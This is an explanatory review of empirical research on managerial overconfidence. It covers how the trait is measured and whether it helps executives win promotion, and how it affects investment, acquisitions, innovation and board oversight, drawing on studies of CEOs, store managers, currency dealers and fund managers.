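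Waiting to exercise options also postpones income tax. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, add that some executives use financial contracts to limit their losses if the share price falls, so they carry less risk than they appear to. Some boards forbid executives to exercise their options at all. Procrastination seems a less likely explanation, because over two-thirds of the chief executives who kept options to the final year had made other trades in their own portfolios in the previous two years.

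### Press reports, forecasts and interviews

Researchers have also measured overconfidence by tallying how the business press describes chief executives. Li and Tong's *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* reports that 895 of 1,200 chief executives between 1980 and 1994 were overconfident by this measure. But journalists can report only how someone comes across, and good results can make almost anyone sound confident. They also seldom write about the executives who might have got the job instead, so press reports are of little use for comparing candidates.

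Forecasts measure overconfidence more directly. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns over ten years from executives, mainly chief financial officers. Each forecast included a range that the executive was 80% sure would contain the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges did. According to McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs*, a textbook note on the study, the typical range was 14.5 percentage points wide, about a third of the 42.2 points covered by the middle 80% of actual returns.

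This is overprecision, and executives who were overprecise about the market tended to be overprecise about their own firms too. The hit rate is less certain than a sample of 13,300 forecasts would suggest, because every executive in a given quarter was forecasting the same market, and ten years contain only about 40 quarters. Those years include the financial crisis, but the textbook reports that the ranges were also much too narrow in calmer years.

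The study cannot show whether overprecision helps anyone win promotion, because executives who all underestimate risk by the same factor have no advantage over one another.

Graham, Harvey and Puri gave personality tests to senior executives and found that American chief executives were significantly more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than the general public (*Managerial attitudes and corporate actions*, 2013). Duke University's Fuqua School of Business reported that 80% of the chief executives were "very optimistic", compared with 65% of chief financial officers (*Study: CEOs Are More Optimistic, More Open To Risk*). But optimism is an error only if things turn out worse than expected, and people who have risen to the top of a large company have some reason to expect things to go well. Their tolerance for risk also makes it harder to interpret late exercise of stock options as a mistake.

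Kaplan and colleagues compared late exercise of options with assessments by ghSMART, a consulting firm that interviews candidates for senior jobs for about four hours and grades them on 30 characteristics. Of more than 2,600 candidates, 67 later ran public companies, and nine of these kept valuable options until the final year. The interviewers had given those nine lower grades for listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill and keeping commitments, all weaknesses that psychologists have linked to overconfidence. They had also graded the nine as less calm under pressure and slower to act, which psychologists would not predict.

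The grades overlap so much that Kaplan and colleagues summarize most of the pattern as lower general ability. This finding is tentative because it rests on only nine people. It can still be consistent with Goel and Thakor's assumption that overconfidence and ability are unrelated among candidates. Everyone in this comparison became a chief executive, and a less able person who does so has probably had some other advantage, such as luck or overconfidence. Overconfident chief executives could therefore be less able on average even if overconfident candidates were not.

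### How many chief executives are overconfident?

The measures of overconfidence agree only loosely. In Malmendier and Tate's data, the correlation between exercising options late and keeping them to the final year was 0.25, and share buying was almost unrelated to either. Kaplan and colleagues found that chief executives who kept options to the final year resembled those whose companies forecast higher earnings than they achieved, but not those whose companies forecast a single figure instead of a range, a rough sign of overprecision.

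The share of chief executives who count as overconfident depends mostly on the rule:

| Measure | Who counts as overconfident | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Late exercise at 67% (Malmendier and Tate) | 58 of 113 who had the chance at least twice | 51% |
| Option kept to the final year (Malmendier and Tate) | 85 of 661 | 13% |
| Option over 40% in the money kept to the final year (Kaplan and colleagues) | 9 of 67 | 13% |
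| More years of buying shares than selling (Malmendier and Tate) | 97 of 158 with long tenures | 61% |
| Options at least 100% in the money, twice (Li and Tong) | 35.2% of 4,596 | 35% |
| Press descriptions (cited by Li and Tong) | 895 of 1,200 | 75% |

Even if researchers agreed on a figure, they would still need a fair comparison group. Most people have no executive stock options to keep. Chief financial officers do, but few are serious candidates for the top job. In Li and Tong's data, only 4% of the insiders who replaced a retiring chief executive had been chief financial officers, while 53% had been chief operating officers. The best comparison is with the other senior managers in the same company when the post fell vacant.

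### Comparing candidates in the same company

Banerjee, Dai and colleagues made this comparison in *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (2014). They found 3,188 changes of chief executive at large American companies between 1994 and 2011. In 1,907 of these, the new chief executive came from inside the company, usually from about four senior managers with available data.

Few managers below the top have the long option records that Malmendier and Tate's rule requires, so Banerjee and colleagues used a simpler measure. They divided the average gain a manager could make on each option she was free to exercise by the share price. A higher figure means she is holding options with larger gains relative to the share price.

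Two hypothetical colleagues at a company with a $50 share price illustrate how the score works. Anna and Ben each received 10,000 options at $20 some years ago and another 10,000 at $45 more recently. Anna has kept all of hers, so her average gain would be $17.50 per option, which is divided by the share price to give a score of 0.35. Ben has exercised his $20 options and would gain $5 on each of the rest, so his score is 0.10. The difference between their scores is about one standard deviation in Banerjee and colleagues' sample.

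Carla joined the company later and received only the $45 options. She also scores 0.10, although she has never had the chance to exercise late. Some apparent confidence may therefore reflect long service at a company whose shares have risen. Banerjee and colleagues took account of tenure and found similar results among managers who had been there at least four years. This reduces the problem, but a manager who arrived ten years ago may still hold options with a lower exercise price than one who arrived five years ago.

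The statistical model gives each candidate a weight that depends on her score, current job, pay, age and shareholding. Her chance of promotion is her weight divided by the total weight of all candidates at her company. Candidates compete only with their own colleagues, who face the same share price, so a boom at one company cannot make its managers look more confident than their rivals.

If four candidates are equally likely to become chief executive, each has a 25% chance. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a manager who scores one standard deviation higher on the option measure of overconfidence has a chance about 4.6 percentage points greater, which brings it to nearly 30%. Each of her three rivals then has about 23.5%. The advantage appeared with several versions of the measure, including one based on the 67% rule.

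One such contest would make chief executives only slightly more confident than the people they beat. If confidence follows a bell curve, an advantage of this size implies that the average winner is about a sixth of a standard deviation more confident than the average candidate. If the most confident fifth of candidates count as overconfident, they would get about a quarter of the jobs. A much larger difference between chief executives and ordinary employees would have to come from earlier promotions or from something other than selection.

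The advantage may also disappear among the most confident managers. When Banerjee and colleagues allowed for a curved relationship between confidence and promotion, they found that very high confidence could reduce a manager's chance of promotion. Santos-Pinto's model of effort predicts a similar reversal, but the same pattern would appear if boards noticed extreme overconfidence and avoided it.

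These estimates show that managers who hold valuable options are more likely to become chief executive, but not that overconfidence helps them win. Good results in a manager's division may both raise her confidence and earn her the promotion. A manager who hopes for the top job may also keep her options because cashing them in could look like a lack of faith in the company. In both cases, the confidence measure would predict promotion even if the contest did not favour overconfidence. The data also treat every senior manager as a candidate, so the more confident ones may have been promoted more often because they wanted the job more.

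Banerjee and colleagues also found that companies with more confident managers were more likely to promote from within. One standard deviation more confidence was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in that chance, from a base of 59%. They read this as a preference for confident candidates. However, the comparison is between companies, and a board whose company's share price has risen has other reasons to choose an insider. They adjusted for stock returns, but accounting for everything that had pleased the board would require a long and detailed record.

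The study was published in 2020 as *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs*, with the same central finding. In slides with the same title, Banerjee and colleagues give the increase as 25% to 30%, still using changes up to 2011. UNSW Business School's *Succession planning checklist* describes a larger sample for the published study, of 10,595 executives with data up to 2016. The 4.6-point figure therefore comes from the draft, and the final estimate may be somewhat different.

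### Deliberate choice or mistaken luck

Banerjee and colleagues' draft offers two explanations for the advantage. Boards may choose confident people on purpose, because a slow-growing company needs someone who will take risks. Or they may mistake a risk-taker's luck for skill. To tell these apart, Banerjee and colleagues looked at which kinds of company favoured confident candidates most:

| Where confidence helped more | Consistent with deliberate choice | Consistent with mistaking luck for skill |
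|---|---|---|
| Large companies | Yes, if they are mature and cautious | Yes, if individual skill is harder to see there |
| Companies with low risk | Yes | No clear prediction |
| Companies with little research or few patents | Yes | No clear prediction |
| Boards whose directors hold many other directorships | No clear prediction | Yes, as they have less time to check |
| Boards that shareholders find hard to remove | Yes, if such boards can afford to be bold | Yes, if such boards are less careful |
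| Companies that had made more acquisitions | Yes, if they want to continue | No, this suggests that directors share the candidate's tastes |

The evidence that companies deliberately choose confident leaders is weaker than it looks, because almost any pattern would have fit the draft's predictions. The draft predicts that cautious companies will choose confident leaders to change, and that innovative companies will choose them to stay as they are. Only the first prediction held up. The better evidence is that large and low-risk companies rose in value after appointing confident leaders, while other companies did not.

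The main evidence that boards mistake luck for skill is that confident candidates had a larger advantage when directors held more directorships. Such directors have less time to check whether a good result came from skill. But they probably also sit disproportionately on large companies' boards, where confident candidates did better anyway. The published version's abstract mentions only busy and entrenched boards, and no longer mentions a desire for change. Even so, one of the researchers, Mark Humphery-Jenner, told UNSW Business School that companies might choose confident leaders for innovation or renewal.

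Deciding between these explanations requires data on how each candidate's own projects turned out. If boards mistake luck for skill, overconfident managers should win promotion after a big success and lose their advantage after a big failure. If boards want boldness for its own sake, they should still favour a confident manager whose results have been ordinary. Banerjee and colleagues had data on pay, options and whole companies, which are too coarse for this test. A study that followed division heads and their divisions' profits over several years could test this.

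### Retirements, dismissals and outside hires

Boards may look more carefully at a candidate's confidence after an overconfident chief executive has failed. Li and Tong examined 707 retirements and 356 apparent dismissals between 1992 and 2010. They classed managers as overconfident if they had at least twice kept options that were 100% or more in the money, and as diffident if they had repeatedly exercised options with gains of 30% or less. Everyone else counted as "rational". When an overconfident chief executive left, the results were:

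| How the overconfident chief executive left | Overconfident senior managers | Overconfident successors from inside | Overconfident successors from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 49.5% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| Apparently dismissed | 43.4% | 39.8% | 18.4% |

When a chief executive retired, the figures imply that an overconfident insider was about one and a half times as likely to get the job as a colleague who was not overconfident. After a dismissal, overconfident insiders were slightly less likely than their colleagues to get it, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Boards also hired outsiders more often after dismissals (28% of the time, against 11% after retirements), and the outsiders they chose were mostly "rational".

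Li and Tong conclude that boards can recognize overconfidence and correct for it. This fits poorly with the idea that boards promote overconfident people by accident, unless they start looking for overconfidence only after a failure. In the published version, *Who shall succeed?* (2022), Li and Tong add that boards also tend to pick "rational" successors in recessions and when a company changes its strategy. The finding about strategy changes conflicts with the claim in Banerjee and colleagues' draft that companies choose overconfident leaders to change direction.

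Share prices could explain much of Li and Tong's pattern. A manager can count as overconfident only if the share price has reached twice the exercise price of her options, which seldom happens at a company in trouble. Companies that dismissed their chief executives had usually done worse than others in their industry, so their managers would often count as "rational" simply because they had no large gains to leave untouched. The same would be true in a recession. At a company whose shares have tripled, the retiring chief executive and her successor could both count as overconfident because of the rise in the share price.

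Comparing successors with their own colleagues is less exposed to this problem, because they all hold options in the same company. But this comparison is biased in another way, because Li and Tong classed successors partly on what they did after becoming chief executive, which gave successors more years in which to hold on to options twice. Li and Tong report similar results when they use only the years before promotion. Their count of dismissals is also partly guesswork, because it includes anyone who left before about age 59, was still alive and did not stay on the board. Some of these people had probably found better jobs.

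The high share of overconfident managers under overconfident chief executives suggests another way such managers may become chief executives themselves. A chief executive who hires people like herself fills the pool from which the board will choose her successor. Guenzel and Malmendier cite a 2018 estimate that overconfident chief executives are seven times as likely as others to appoint an overconfident chief financial officer. If such hiring is common, a board with no preference for overconfidence would still often appoint overconfident insiders. Dismissing the chief executive and hiring a successor from outside would interrupt the cycle.

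Companies do not seem to avoid hiring overconfident chief executives from other companies. Ding (2023), in *Do overconfident CEOs face a disadvantage in the managerial job market?*, followed about 3,380 chief executives from 1992 to 2021 and found that overconfident ones were 4.3% more likely than others to get the top job at another company. They also got it sooner and tended to move to larger companies in the same industry. The advantage was mostly limited to those who had left voluntarily.

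Ding's result is compatible with Li and Tong's because Ding compares people who were already chief executives, while Li and Tong count outsiders of every kind. Share prices may again partly explain Ding's result. Ding used the 67% rule, so the overconfident group consists of people whose companies' shares had risen a good deal, and other boards would want to hire them.

### Confidence measured in childhood

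These studies of executives all measure confidence in people who already have successful careers. Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Top Jobs*, measured it much earlier in life, using a survey that has followed about 17,000 people born in Britain in one week of 1970.

The survey tested the children's abilities at ages 5, 10 and 16, and at 10 and 16 it also asked them to rate how clever they were and how good they were at particular subjects. Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure ranked everyone by test results and again by self-assessment. Children who rated themselves more highly than others with similar test results counted as more overconfident. This measures overestimation and, because it ranks people against one another, partly measures overplacement too.

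They then looked at 3,602 of these people who were working full-time at 42. About 24% of the men and 16% of the women had "top jobs", which included senior managers as well as professionals such as doctors and lawyers. People who had been one standard deviation more overconfident as children were 3.5 percentage points more likely to have such a job. A one-standard-deviation difference in ability was associated with a gap of almost 12 points.

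Overconfidence explains only a small part of the difference between men and women. The men had been about 0.25 standard deviations more overconfident, and 0.25 times 3.5 is roughly 0.9 points, or 11% of the 8.1-point gap. After Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure allowed for education, family and other circumstances, the effect of one standard deviation fell from 3.5 to about 1.4 points, and the share of the gap it explained fell to 5%. Neither share is clearly right, because the lower one leaves out any benefit overconfident people gained by aiming for better universities or more lucrative subjects, and the higher one may include advantages that came from a privileged home.

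The effect was almost the same for men and women but was concentrated among graduates. For them, a one-standard-deviation increase in overconfidence added 3.2 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.8 for everyone else. Overconfidence seems to help mainly people who already have the qualifications for a top job.

The survey measured confidence before anyone had a career, so success at work cannot have caused it. The tests may still have missed some real talent. A child who knew from her schoolwork that she was more able than her test results showed would count as overconfident, and her talent might later get her a good job. This is less of a problem with 18 tests over 11 years than it would be with a single exam.

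The study also cannot show whether overconfident people were more likely to be selected for top jobs or more likely to pursue them. More than half of the effect disappeared once Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure controlled for education, which suggests that overconfident teenagers chose different courses or stayed in education longer. Many of them may have reached top jobs because they set out to become lawyers or managers when equally able classmates did not.

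## Company records: what happens after the promotion

A chief executive controls far more money than she did as head of a division, so overconfidence could cost the company much more after her promotion. It could also help if it leads her to back good projects that a cautious leader would refuse. If she was a bad choice, she may still learn from her results, or the board may restrain or dismiss her.

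### Investment and acquisitions

An overconfident chief executive overestimates her projects, so she will want to invest too much. But she will also think investors undervalue her company, so she will dislike raising money by selling new shares. She will therefore tend to overinvest when the company has plenty of cash and hold back when it has little. Malmendier and Tate's 2005 study found that investment did follow cash flow more closely at late exercisers' companies. Lower ability might explain this instead, because Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern under less able chief executives, and late exercisers tended to be less able.

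Overconfident leaders also seem to invest more overall. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014) measured confidence with the option score from the previous section, where the hypothetical managers Anna and Ben differed by 0.25. Before 2002, companies whose leaders scored 0.25 higher tended to spend an extra 0.47% or so of their assets on buildings and equipment each year. For a company with $10 billion of assets, that is $47 million a year.

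Acquisitions are larger and rarer bets. Suppose a business worth $1 billion is for sale at $1.2 billion, and merging with it would actually save $100 million. A calibrated chief executive refuses to pay $1.2 billion for something worth $1.1 billion to her company. An overconfident one expects to save $300 million, so she values the business at $1.3 billion. If she has the cash, she buys it and her shareholders lose $100 million. If she has to pay with 24 million new shares that trade at $50 each but that she believes are worth $60, she thinks the price is $1.44 billion and declines.

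Overconfidence could therefore lead to more acquisitions or fewer. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) examined 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994 and found that overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. If a calibrated chief executive had a 10% chance of making one in a given year, an overconfident one would have about a 15.5% chance. The difference was largest at companies that did not need outside finance and for acquisitions outside the company's own line of business.

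Investors also liked these leaders' acquisitions less. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares lost an average of 0.90%, after adjusting for market movements, if the chief executive had kept options until their final year, compared with 0.12% under other chief executives. These price changes reflect only what investors expect, but Malmendier and Tate see no reason why investors would misjudge one group's acquisitions more than the other's.

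They also consider other explanations. Executives with good inside information should not make worse acquisitions, and those who simply like risk should not prefer to pay in cash or to diversify. Empire-builders, who want to run a bigger company even at shareholders' expense, would have no reason to keep so much of their own money in the company.

It is harder to rule out that acquisitive companies choose overconfident leaders. Malmendier and Tate assume in their predictions that chance determines which companies get them. Their results held when they compared each company with itself over time. This removes lasting differences between companies, but not the effect of a company changing its plans when it changes its leader. In their study of successions, Banerjee and colleagues found that confident candidates did especially well at companies whose past acquisitions had gone badly for shareholders.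 Some boards may want more acquisitions regardless of the results, and choose a leader who will make them.

### Innovation

Backing uncertain projects may be more useful in research. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low, 2012) found that overconfident chief executives took on riskier projects and spent more on innovation between 1993 and 2003. Their companies also obtained more patents, and more citations to those patents, for a given amount of research spending. In an earlier version with the same title, Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2010) reported that the gains appeared only in innovative industries, and that overconfidence was not associated with lower sales, profitability or market value.

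The study period includes the technology boom of the late 1990s, when soaring share prices gave many executives at innovative companies large gains on stock options that they could leave unexercised. Those companies might have patented more under any leader. Hirshleifer and colleagues also measured confidence from press reports, but that measure has the same weakness.

Confident candidates had a larger advantage at companies with little research and few patents. If the gains occur only in innovative industries, boards seem to put confident leaders in the wrong companies. Yet Banerjee and colleagues found that companies obtained more patents after promoting confident insiders, without spending significantly more on research. These leaders may have made better use of research already under way, but the data cannot show this.

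### Effects on company value

Banerjee and colleagues used Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts, to judge whether confident insiders were good for shareholders. Two and three years after the succession, companies that had chosen more confident insiders had neither a higher nor a lower Q on average. Among large companies and among low-risk ones, those with more confident leaders had a higher Q. They also invested more, which suggests that cautious companies had been passing up good projects.

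An average of zero could hide large effects in both directions. Suppose that mature companies are worth $10 billion under a cautious leader and $11 billion under a confident one. Volatile companies are worth $12.5 billion under a cautious leader and $11.5 billion under a confident one. If companies chose leaders at random, confidence would make no difference on average. If every board chose the better leader for its company, confident leaders would run the mature companies, worth $11 billion each, and cautious leaders would run the volatile ones, worth $12.5 billion each. Confidence would then seem to reduce a company's value by $1.5 billion, even though each company with a confident leader was worth $1 billion more than it would have been under a cautious one.

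Researchers can adjust for size, risk and past value, as Banerjee and colleagues did, but not for everything a board knows about its company's prospects. The studies of investment, acquisitions and patents have the same problem.

Banerjee and colleagues also found no loss of value when busy or entrenched boards appointed confident leaders. They inferred that these boards do not tend to pick people of low ability who got lucky. But Goel and Thakor's model shows that a board could mistake luck for skill and still get an able chief executive whose moderate overconfidence helps the company.

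### Learning from a ranking every quarter

Chief executives have few chances to learn from their mistakes. Guenzel and Malmendier give the example of the Airbus A380, an airliner that cost $25 billion and never made a profit. Executives insisted for years that demand would rise. When Airbus announced in 2019 that it would stop making the plane, its shareholders gained $1.9 billion in a day. Overconfidence may have delayed the decision, but so may reluctance to write off the money already spent.

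Managers who get frequent, clear feedback should find it easier to correct themselves. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) tests this at a chain of food and drink stores. Every quarter, the company ranks its store managers on profit, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's assessment. Managers in the top fifth typically receive a bonus of 36% of base salary, while those in the bottom fifth typically receive 13%. Each manager is given the complete ranking and discusses it with a superior.

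In late 2015, the researchers asked managers to predict which of five bands they would place in for that quarter's ranking. Each band covered about 60 of the roughly 300 stores. A correct answer earned about $22 if the researchers drew that part of the study for payment. The researchers promised to keep the answers from the company, so managers had little reason to boast.

A third of the managers predicted that they would finish in the top band, and only a tenth predicted the bottom one. 47% predicted too high a band and 17% too low. The average prediction was 0.6 of a band too high, or about 36 places. This is overplacement if the managers should have known better, but the errors alone do not prove that. In a typical quarter, managers in the second-best band had a 27% chance of staying there and a 24% chance of rising to the top one. A little good news about her store could reasonably lead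 such a manager to predict the top band, even though she would probably be wrong.

For 77 managers with long enough records, Huffman and colleagues used each manager's results from the previous eight quarters to work out what that manager should have predicted. By this standard, 48% were overconfident and 21% underconfident. Managers with more than two years' experience were no better calibrated than newer ones.

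The managers might have had information that the rankings did not show. The researchers tested this by adding private information to a model of rational learning, in whatever form best fitted the predictions. The share of managers classified as overconfident fell only from 45% to 43%, and the share classified as underconfident only from 26% to 25%.

A better explanation may be that managers misremember their results. The researchers asked them to recall their rank in a tournament whose results they had received about two months earlier, and offered $1.50 for an answer within ten places. About a fifth were that accurate. Another 56% remembered a better rank than they had earned and 24% a worse one, and the average error was more than 30 places in the manager's favour. The best performers remembered their ranks well, perhaps because they had nothing to gain from forgetting.

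Among managers with the same actual results, those who remembered a rank one standard deviation better also predicted a finish about half a band higher. When Huffman and colleagues added these memory errors to their model of learning, the model produced most of the overconfidence they had observed. It fit this well partly because they chose, for each manager, the type of memory that best matched that manager's prediction, but it still did better than competing models when they didn't do this.

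However, overconfidence may instead produce the flattering memory, because a manager who has forgotten her rank and thinks highly of herself will guess a good one. A researcher could test this by reminding some managers of their true ranks just before they make their predictions. If false memories sustain overconfidence, the reminder should reduce it.

These results challenge Gervais and Odean's prediction that experience eventually corrects overconfidence. In their model, traders remember correctly how often they succeeded. If people instead remember their records as better than they were, a longer career need not make them better calibrated.

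Overconfident store managers did no better or worse than others in the next two quarters' rankings, nor were they significantly more likely to stay with the company. This contest therefore did not noticeably favour them, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage. They tended to make higher profits but get worse customer service scores. They also hired fewer assistant managers than the company recommended, which could explain both.

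The company multiplies a manager's four scores instead of adding them, which may help to cancel out such differences. A manager who scores 3 on everything gets 81, while one who scores 4 for profit, 2 for service and 3 for the other two gets 72, although both average 3. An employer who looked only at profit would have favoured the overconfident managers.

### Dismissal and succession

If leaders do not correct themselves, boards can replace them. *CEO optimism and forced turnover* (Campbell, Gallmeyer and colleagues, 2011) found that boards were more likely to dismiss chief executives with very high or very low optimism than those in between. Goel and Thakor predicted this pattern. Such dismissals would limit overconfidence without eliminating it, because the chief executive least likely to be dismissed would still be somewhat overconfident.

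The pattern may depend on the board. According to Li and Tong, it appears only in American companies with good governance. They also cite a 2013 study by Choi and colleagues, which included companies outside the United States and found that overconfident chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs regardless of the quality of governance.

Part of the pattern in the option records could also arise without any error by the chief executive. A chief executive who correctly expects trouble will cash in her options early and so look pessimistic. If the trouble arrives and the board dismisses her, the data will show a pessimist losing her job, even though she judged the company's prospects well.

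A board that dismisses a chief executive may still choose a similar successor. In Campbell (2014), *CEO optimism and the board's choice of successor*, boards that had employed a moderately optimistic chief executive were more likely to choose another moderately optimistic one, especially if the directors were independent or had strong reputations. Campbell argues that boards learn from success which level of optimism works. A board that has only had an overconfident leader has no experience of moderate optimism to learn from.

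Overconfident leaders can also surround themselves with people who share their errors. Guenzel and Malmendier cite an estimate from Malmendier and colleagues that overconfident chief executives are seven times as likely as others to appoint an overconfident finance chief. If other chief executives did so 10% of the time, overconfident ones would do so 70% of the time. If the estimate refers to odds, as such results often do, the figure would be about 44%. Either way, the finance chief, who is best placed to question the chief executive's forecasts, would often share her optimism. However, both might look overconfident simply because they hold options in the same successful company.

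### Stricter boards

Directors can restrain an overconfident leader without removing her. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, American reforms, chiefly the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and a fully independent audit committee. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda used these reforms to test whether closer oversight affects overconfident chief executives differently from others.

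The reforms seem to have restrained confident leaders. In the company with $10 billion of assets, the extra yearly investment that went with a score 0.25 higher fell from $47 million before the reforms to $12 million afterwards. When Banerjee and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, the extra investment fell from $36 million to $13 million. Confident leaders' companies also became less risky and paid higher dividends, and their acquisitions did better in the long run.

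Shareholders appear to have benefited. When each company was compared with itself, a score 0.25 higher went with about $240 million of extra market value before the reforms and about $600 million afterwards. If boards had mainly blocked good projects, lower investment would have reduced the companies' value.

The reforms came soon after the technology boom ended, which complicates the comparison. Many executives with high scores in the late 1990s ran companies whose shares had soared, and those companies might have cut investment after the crash anyway. Banerjee and colleagues' best answer is that companies with confident leaders showed no similar change if they had met the new requirements before 2002. The crash should have affected those companies too, unless they were mostly in industries that had missed the boom.

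Even if the reforms caused the improvement, they may have worked partly by changing who became chief executive. Independent directors might restrain an overconfident leader, or they might choose more carefully among confident candidates. Researchers could separate these effects by following only chief executives who held the same job before and after 2002.

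## Surveys and trading records of traders, forecasters and fund managers

Currency dealers find out every day whether they have made or lost money, and they can lose their jobs after a bad run. If quick feedback and high stakes corrected overconfidence, dealers should show very little of it. Banks also have clear ranks, from trainee to head trader, so researchers can check whether senior dealers are more overconfident than junior ones.

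### How overconfident are currency dealers?

In *Overconfidence in Currency Markets*, Oberlechner and Osler (2009) report a survey they sent to every foreign-exchange dealing bank in North America in June 2002. Dealers completed 416 of the 1,080 questionnaires. They had good reason to forecast well, because their annual bonuses typically exceeded $100,000 and depended largely on their own trading profits.

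Each dealer forecast the dollar's exchange rate against five currencies for the following December and June, and gave a range for each forecast that they were 90% sure would contain the actual rate. The ranges should have missed 10% of the time, but they missed 39% of the time for December and 76% for June, which suggests severe overprecision.

Some of those misses could be bad luck. The dealers were all forecasting the same five rates, and an unusually turbulent year would have surprised even well-calibrated ones. Oberlechner and Osler therefore worked out how wide the ranges should have been, given how much each rate had moved in the past. On average, the dealers' ranges were only about half that wide. For example, if past movements justified a range of $0.90 to $1.10 for the euro, a typical dealer's range would be $0.95 to $1.05. A manager in Goel and Thakor's model who made this error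 would have a C of about 2 and would take twice as much risk as she meant to.

The dealers' typical error was usually more than twice as large as the error from assuming that the rate would not change. Even proprietary traders, who speculate with the bank's own money and often hold positions for a month or more, did worse than this simple rule in nine out of ten comparisons.

The survey also asked dealers to rate their success relative to other currency traders from 1 to 7, where 4 meant average. The mean answer was 5.06. Three-quarters of the dealers put themselves above average and about one in twenty below it, which is overplacement. Most of them worked at leading banks, where dealers may be better than average, but those at lesser banks rated themselves almost as highly.

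The dealers' superiors also rated them generously, giving an average of 4.6 for overall contribution, but these ratings were almost uncorrelated with the dealers' ratings of themselves. Dealers whose ranges were too narrow were only slightly more likely than others to overrate their success (the correlation was 0.15).

### Does overconfidence rise with rank?

Overconfidence barely changed with experience:

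| Years of trading | How much too narrow the dealer's ranges were | Dealer's self-rating minus superior's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 46% | 0.50 |
| 9–14 | 47% | 0.47 |
| 15 or more | 50% | 0.65 |

Chance could easily explain these small differences, and Oberlechner and Osler found no reliable differences by age or rank either. The market evidently does not weed out overconfident dealers. People who had traded for over 15 years, through thousands of gains and losses, still gave ranges half as wide as they should have been. This is a problem for Friedman's argument that losses drive irrational traders away, and is what we would expect from Hirshleifer and Luo's model, in which overconfident traders survive.

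The same figures fit poorly with the tournament explanation. Head traders have won several promotions, so if each promotion had strongly favoured the most overconfident candidate, they should be much more overconfident than trainees.

Head traders may be somewhat more overconfident. Their ranges were 62% too narrow, compared with 46% in the best-calibrated rank, and they rated themselves 1.13 points higher than their superiors did, compared with 0.41 for trainees and junior traders. But the estimates for head traders are very imprecise. The true figure for their ranges could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 89% too narrow, so the results are consistent with either moderate selection for overconfidence or none.

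The gap in ratings is also likely to grow with rank even if nobody becomes more overconfident, because dealers compared themselves with currency traders in general, while superiors compared them with others of the same rank. A head trader who is better than most traders but average for a head trader could give herself a 6 and get a 4 from her superior, and both ratings would be accurate.

Proprietary traders provide a better hint of selection. Dealers regard proprietary trading as a highly desirable job, and proprietary traders were significantly more overconfident than salespeople by both measures. But banks usually choose them from experienced interbank dealers, who trade with other banks, so they should be compared with those dealers instead. Salespeople may differ because less overconfident people prefer to work in sales, which would be an entry effect.

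Similar overconfidence at every rank could also mean that promotion favours overconfident traders while experience slowly reduces their overconfidence. If the researchers can still identify the junior dealers of 2002, they could check whether those who gave the narrowest ranges became head traders.

At least one kind of overconfidence seems to hurt a trader's standing with employers. *Trading on illusions*, a 2003 study by Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues, tested 107 traders in four organizations for the illusion of control, a form of overestimation in which people believe they can influence chance outcomes. Traders who were more prone to it on a computer task had lower ratings from their managers and lower total pay. If employers promote the people they rate and pay most highly, this error should slow a trader's career. However, a trader could easily make this error without underestimating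 risk, or the reverse.

Overconfidence rose with experience among German stock-market forecasters. *The Dynamics of Overconfidence* (Deaves, Lüders and Schröder, 2005) used a monthly survey of about 350 finance practitioners by ZEW, an economic research centre in Mannheim. From February 2003, the survey asked forecasters to predict the DAX, the main German share index, six months ahead and to give a range they were 90% sure the index would fall within.

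Two years of six-month forecasts cover only about four non-overlapping periods, so Deaves and colleagues converted each six-month range into a one-month range. If monthly returns are independent, the spread of cumulative returns grows with the square root of time, so a forecaster who allows 490 points either way over six months should allow 200 over one month (490/√6). Their estimates imply that the outcome fell outside the one-month range about 43% of the time for a newcomer to financial markets and about 51% of the time for someone with 20 years' experience.

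Experienced forecasters' ranges missed the outcome more often than other people's because their forecasts were less accurate. Deaves and colleagues conclude that these forecasters had learned to be overconfident, but that should have made them surer and narrowed their ranges, which were no narrower than other people's. The study also compared different people at one time, so it could not have separated learning from selection even if the experienced forecasters had been surer of themselves.

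### Confidence after a success

Deaves and colleagues also followed each forecaster from month to month, which is better evidence of learning. Forecasters narrowed their ranges by about 4% of the average width after the DAX landed inside their range, and widened them by about 5% after a miss. Most of these forecasters had previously missed far more than 10% of the time, so a single hit did not justify narrower ranges.

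In Gervais and Odean's model, traders become overconfident because they give themselves too much credit for successes. The German forecasters seem to have reacted as strongly to failures as to successes, so the survey does not support that explanation.

The forecasters may not have reacted to their successes or their misses. Suppose that a forecaster randomly gives a range of 400 points in some months and 600 in others, and that the narrow range succeeds 50% of the time and the wide one 65%. Most of her successes will come in months when she gave the wide range, so her next range will be 13 points narrower on average after a success and 18 points wider after a miss. These changes are 3% and 4% of her average range, not much smaller than the ones in the survey, even though she chose every range at random. Deaves and colleagues could check for this by taking forecasters who gave equally wide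 ranges and comparing those who were right with those who were wrong.

Fund managers also seem to change their behaviour after doing well. *Overconfidence among Professional Investors* (Pütz and Ruenzi, 2007), which they later extended to cover 1999 to 2008, examines how much American share funds traded. It measures trading by turnover, which is a fund's purchases or sales, whichever is smaller, divided by its average assets. If a $200 million fund sells $60 million of shares and replaces them, and also invests $40 million of new money halfway through the year, its turnover is 60/220, or 27%, because the new money does not count as extra trading.

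Fund turnover averaged 91% a year. A fund's turnover was about 6 percentage points higher after a year in which it had the best return than after a year in which it barely made the top fifth. The estimate compares each fund with its own average, so the difference is not due to some funds always trading more. The worst performers also traded more, probably because they were abandoning failed strategies.

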